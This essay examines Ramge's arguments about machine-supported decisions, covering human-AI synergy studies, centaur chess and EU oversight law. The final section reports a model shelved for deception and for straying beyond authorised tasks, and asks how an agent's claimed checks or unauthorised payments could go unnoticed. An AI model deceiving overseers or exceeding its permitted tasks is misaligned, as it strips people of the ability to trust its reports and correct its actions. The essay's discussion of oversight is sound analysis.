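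The nickname overstates the system's role in staff decisions, where it gave recommendations and so counts as decision support. It makes sense to treat investments and dismissals differently, because a fund soon sees how an investment performs but never finds out what a dismissed employee would have achieved. Even with prompt feedback, a trading program needs a limit on its losses, because markets can change suddenly.

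Ramge argued in 2018 that once learning machines decide better, faster and more cheaply in some field, nothing will stop their advance there. This is a prediction about competition and does not address whether the change is desirable. In the foreword two years later, he asks whether companies could automate management much further, and partly answers that machines will not free people from having to decide.

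In his conversation with bpb, Ramge talked more about work than about individual decisions. He wanted algorithms to take over tasks such as filing invoices, and thought many people would gladly leave them their tax returns. He said people would still be needed in crafts, teaching and dementia care, partly because simulated empathy is not real empathy. Because employers were short of workers, he worried that automation was moving too slowly. Asked about a clerk at a health insurer, he said that some people in such jobs would feel threatened and others would be glad to escape boring work, and that society had to offer them training and suitable alternatives.

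In his later interview with Sleek, Ramge was blunter about jobs. He said AI would soon do the post-production of films and podcasts with a single click, and people would lose their work. For new ideas in what he called "data-free spaces", it would remain a sparring partner. This applies his first test to creativity, and the test now looks less secure. De Neufville had also doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but gave up that view when they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

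Sorting decisions by occupation is too coarse. A care home draws up a staff rota and also decides whether a confused resident may go out alone. A health insurer handles claims for routine fillings and sometimes for an expensive treatment that few patients have tried. The rota and the claims for fillings are good candidates for software, even though the rota belongs to a caring profession.

### Decisions that shape a person

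Ramge argues that people become who they are by deciding, because decisions draw boundaries, and these boundaries define how people understand themselves and continually re-create their identity. Someone who turns down a promotion to stay near a sick parent has to work out what matters to them. If an app made the same choice for them, they would end up in the same job without having worked that out.

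Ramge applies this to decisions "small and large", shortly after raising the automation of management. Read literally, that includes a clerk approving an invoice. This is hard to believe, and it fits badly with the bpb conversation. There he hoped to hand tedious everyday tasks to machines and saw no problem in people with calculators getting worse at mental arithmetic.

In choosing which decisions to leave to a machine, whether a decision expresses a person's values matters more than its size. A purchasing manager can order a million screws without learning anything about himself. Choosing what to watch forms a person's taste over the years, even if each choice seems trivial. Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that about 75% of the videos people watch on YouTube come from recommendations, and urged people to keep control of their own lives.

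Some business decisions pass this test too. When a bank decides whether to finance weapons manufacturers, it is deciding what kind of bank it wants to be, while approving each loan under that policy is routine. In politics, the choice between keeping schools open and reducing infections reflects on a whole society, and voters can remove the people who made it.

The identity argument is weak where other people bear the consequences. A patient with a suspicious mole has no reason to accept a worse diagnosis for the sake of the doctor's personal growth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* offers an argument that fits such cases better. On this view, human judgment has a moral dimension because it involves imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, and people who rely too much on AI risk abdicating their moral responsibilities. The warning is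 about decision support, so it applies even to a manager who has the last word but simply signs what the system recommends.

Dismissals show how the two arguments differ. Ramge's argument is about what the manager loses by not deciding. The moral argument is also about the employee, who can expect somebody to imagine what losing the job would mean and to answer for the choice. But managers have favourites and grudges, and a consistent system might treat staff more fairly. If good evidence showed that it did, handing over part of the decision could be the responsible thing to do. The manager would then have to answer for the criteria and for trusting the system to apply them.

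## Keeping a person in charge of machine-supported decisions

A manager who approves whatever the system recommends has formal authority but isn't making the decisions. In *We are basically the last generation*, a Goethe-Institut interview about writing and his book *Postdigital* (2020), Ramge said that to stay in charge, people need enough skill to judge a machine's suggestions and the ability to switch it off when it harms, annoys or distracts them.

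### Skill and the off switch

Ramge's example of the skill is his own English. He writes it with Grammarly, a program that checks grammar and suggests better wording. He looks closely at the suggestions and knows the language well enough to tell whether they are improvements, even if he would not have thought of them himself. Over time the program has made fewer suggestions, which he takes as a sign that he is getting better, so he compares it to a coach. (He may also have learned to avoid sentences the program dislikes.)

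Coaching only works for someone who has learned the basics. Ramge imagines children who have a vague idea of what they want to say, type a couple of words and click on whatever the AI suggests. They would never learn to write properly, and the software could not train them. He fears that everyone would stay at a fairly low level, although he also expects machines to lift weak writers to a decent standard. Both could happen, since AI can improve people's texts without improving their ability to write.

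When Ramge tried to have an AI help write *Postdigital*, it "failed miserably", and a failure like that is easy to spot. Current language models write fluent prose, so a reader has to know the subject to notice their mistakes.

People who already have the skill may also lose it. In *Entscheidungsunterstützung im Lichte der KI-Verordnung*, a talk on decision support and European AI law, data protection officer Neiling (2026) asks whether doctors who use AI to find tumours in MRI scans are becoming worse at reading the images. Neiling cites an observational study on the risk that doctors lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. If this happens widely, supervising a machine could weaken the skill needed to supervise it.

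Ramge connects the off switch to what he calls the postdigital age, in which people use digital technology competently and on their own terms. He compares the technology to plastic, which is everywhere and usually does more good than bad but can also be a problem. His examples come from home life, such as keeping the phone off the bedside table. Switching off is harder at work, where it is only useful if people have kept their skills. A bank that switches off its lending software, for example, still needs someone who knows how to assess a loan application.

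The app Ramge wished for, which would warn him when he gives up his autonomy, would need to measure more than how often he accepts a suggestion. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 out of 100 cases and a clerk accepts 97 of its answers. The clerk rejects only three answers, and so accepts at least seven of the ten wrong ones, even though the acceptance rate looks reasonable for such a good assistant. To detect this, the app would need a record of which answers were wrong, for instance because the employer had planted some errors.

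### Better than before, or better than the machine?

The contest Ramge predicted in Sleek, "human with AI vs human without AI", leaves out a third competitor, AI without a human. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, set out the two comparisons as formulas. If *P* is performance, *H* the human and *A* the AI, then:

- augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)
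- synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}

Positive augmentation is a reason to give people AI, but keeping a person involved to get better results is justified only if there is also positive synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations performed better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

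In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combinations did better by 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true gain could be zero. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The shortfall in decision tasks is a problem for Ramge because his book is about decisions.

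The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. The table also includes a 2024 trial, as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in which doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. The first two rows show accuracy in per cent, and the third shows median scores for diagnostic reasoning.

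| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Diagnosing patients | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |

The doctors' gain of two points was too small to rule out chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, which supports Ramge's demand for skill.

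The demand becomes harder to meet as machines improve. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a share *w* of its right answers. Together they are right in *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw* of cases, so the reviewer helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors helps only by wrongly changing less than about 4.4% of its right answers. If the machine is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.4%.

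The evidence so far gives little support for the idea that chatbots make better partners than the AI in the 2024 analysis, most of which was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Peer review takes time, so many of the studies probably used models weaker than today's.

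The same analysis gives some support to Ramge's six steps, because results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. His method is closer to that than to having a person check a finished answer. This is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

Some experiments do find that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, which put the pairs ahead of GPT-4o alone. A much weaker model, which got 39% right by itself, still improved people's accuracy by 16 points. People also did better on questions that the AI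 could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

Conversation may explain the difference. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice but could not ask questions about it. Whenever that advice was wrong, people with AI did worse than people without it. The tasks and the AI also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation.

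The study also suggests that Ramge's skill condition is incomplete. People who were best alone were not always best with AI, and the correlation between the two abilities was at most 0.64. Those who were better at working out what information the AI had got more out of using it, but were no better at solving problems alone. Someone in charge of a machine therefore needs to understand it as well as the subject. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and a model that answers nearly every question correctly leaves a person much less to add.

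The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because they made different errors that cancelled out. The best results came from combining several people with several AI models, which differs from giving one doctor the final decision.

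### What happened to chess teams

Ramge was right that chess teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing alone. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults an engine during the game. Tournaments for teams of people and engines followed. Shoresh (2024) notes in *Modeling the Centaur* that between 2005 and 2008 such teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone. Kasparov thought weaker players could compensate by managing several engines well.

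Correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and think about a move for days, gives an idea of what people can add now. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One of the two opponents he beat had made a clerical error, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding such cases, one game in 120 was decisive, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game that ended in a draw.

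In Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the champion recalls that before the latest engines arrived, he could still win by out-researching his opponents. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move that neither people nor machines had found. Strong events now regularly end without a win. He thinks players' main hope may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where the benefit lies too far ahead for the engine to detect.

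Those draws suggest that a person can rarely add enough to beat another person with an engine. The championship did not test whether a team would lose to an engine alone, because every player was a human with access to engines. But Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that once an engine is far stronger than a person, the person has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. They think people can still be useful in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. Chess leaves little room for setting objectives, because the rules define winning. The owner of the furniture shop, however, has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, because there is no answer for an engine to look up.

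### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements close to Ramge's two conditions. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, who followed wrong AI answers four times out of five, show how strong this tendency can be. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

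Ramge mostly describes what individuals should be able to do, whereas the Act makes companies responsible for enabling them to do it. Human oversight under the Act also has a different purpose, which Neiling explains is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop a rare but disastrous error. When a high-risk system identifies someone biometrically, at least two qualified people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

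These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026), and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). The transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026 (COBALT, 2026).

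Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. Neiling says Article 22 usually does not cover decision support, because a person still decides.

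But a person's signature is not always enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated by the German company SCHUFA can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In Neiling's reading, a low score determines the refusal to such an extent that no human is really deciding any more. This test is useful for augmented intelligence too. If a bank employee would never lend to someone with a low score, the machine has made the decision, even if the employee signs the letter.

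### Ramge's case for lighter rules

Ramge would like to see fewer rules. He told Sleek that hardly anyone in the start-up scene sees Europe's AI regulation as a way to promote innovation, though people often present it that way. He said less regulation would release more momentum, but he did not name a rule he would drop.

Ramge's 2024 paper for the Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, *What Does a Promising Future with AI Look Like?*, explains why he worries about losing momentum. It includes a May 2024 survey of about 5,000 people in Germany by the polling company Civey, in which 23% agreed that AI would improve their lives and 63% disagreed. Ramge argues that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a society that does not trust itself to use a technology well probably won't try.

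He answers the pessimism with an optimistic story set in 2030, in which German authorities still do not let any system make decisions about individual citizens by itself. People with a sense of justice decide on social benefits, asylum, residence permits and prison sentences, and in many cases an AI has to check their decisions for plausibility. This safeguard is much like Article 22, but in the story it rests on a social consensus. Without a law behind it, a government short of staff could easily abandon it.

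The story shows how it could become unclear whether machines are supporting decisions or making them. Authorities automate routine processing in standard cases and pass only special cases to people, and citizens apply for parental allowance on their phones. If software approves a standard application without anyone looking at it, that is an automated decision about a citizen. In schools, a bot marks tests so well that the teacher only needs to look at them quickly. This saves time, but automation bias also starts with such quick checks.

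Many Germans seem to doubt they have the skill Ramge asks for. In the survey, about three quarters did not believe that citizens would quickly learn not to be deceived or manipulated by AI, and 77% expected it to make the powerful even more powerful. Ramge suggests that respondents may understand the technology well but not trust themselves or their country to use it competently. Rules that make companies responsible for oversight might reassure them more than an optimistic story would.

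### When the machine does not follow instructions

Ramge told Goethe-Institut that his worst AI nightmare was "mass manipulation". The 2024 paper treats this mainly as something people do to each other, for example with deepfakes, which it describes as easier to detect and rather boring by 2030. It mentions autonomous weapons only in passing and does not discuss superintelligence or humans losing control of AI. Ramge writes in the paper that whether AI delivers on its promises depends on whether people use it intelligently.

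Keeping a person in charge assumes that the machine does roughly what people tell it to. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

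Both of Ramge's conditions are harder to meet with such a system. He can judge an English sentence by reading it, but if an AI agent reports that it has checked a hundred contracts, the person in charge has to inspect the agent's records or redo some of the checks to verify this. An off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent with access to a bank account could make a payment before anyone does. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dealt with the problem before the public could use the model. The furniture shop owner cannot test a model this way and has to rely on its developer to do so and to act on the results.
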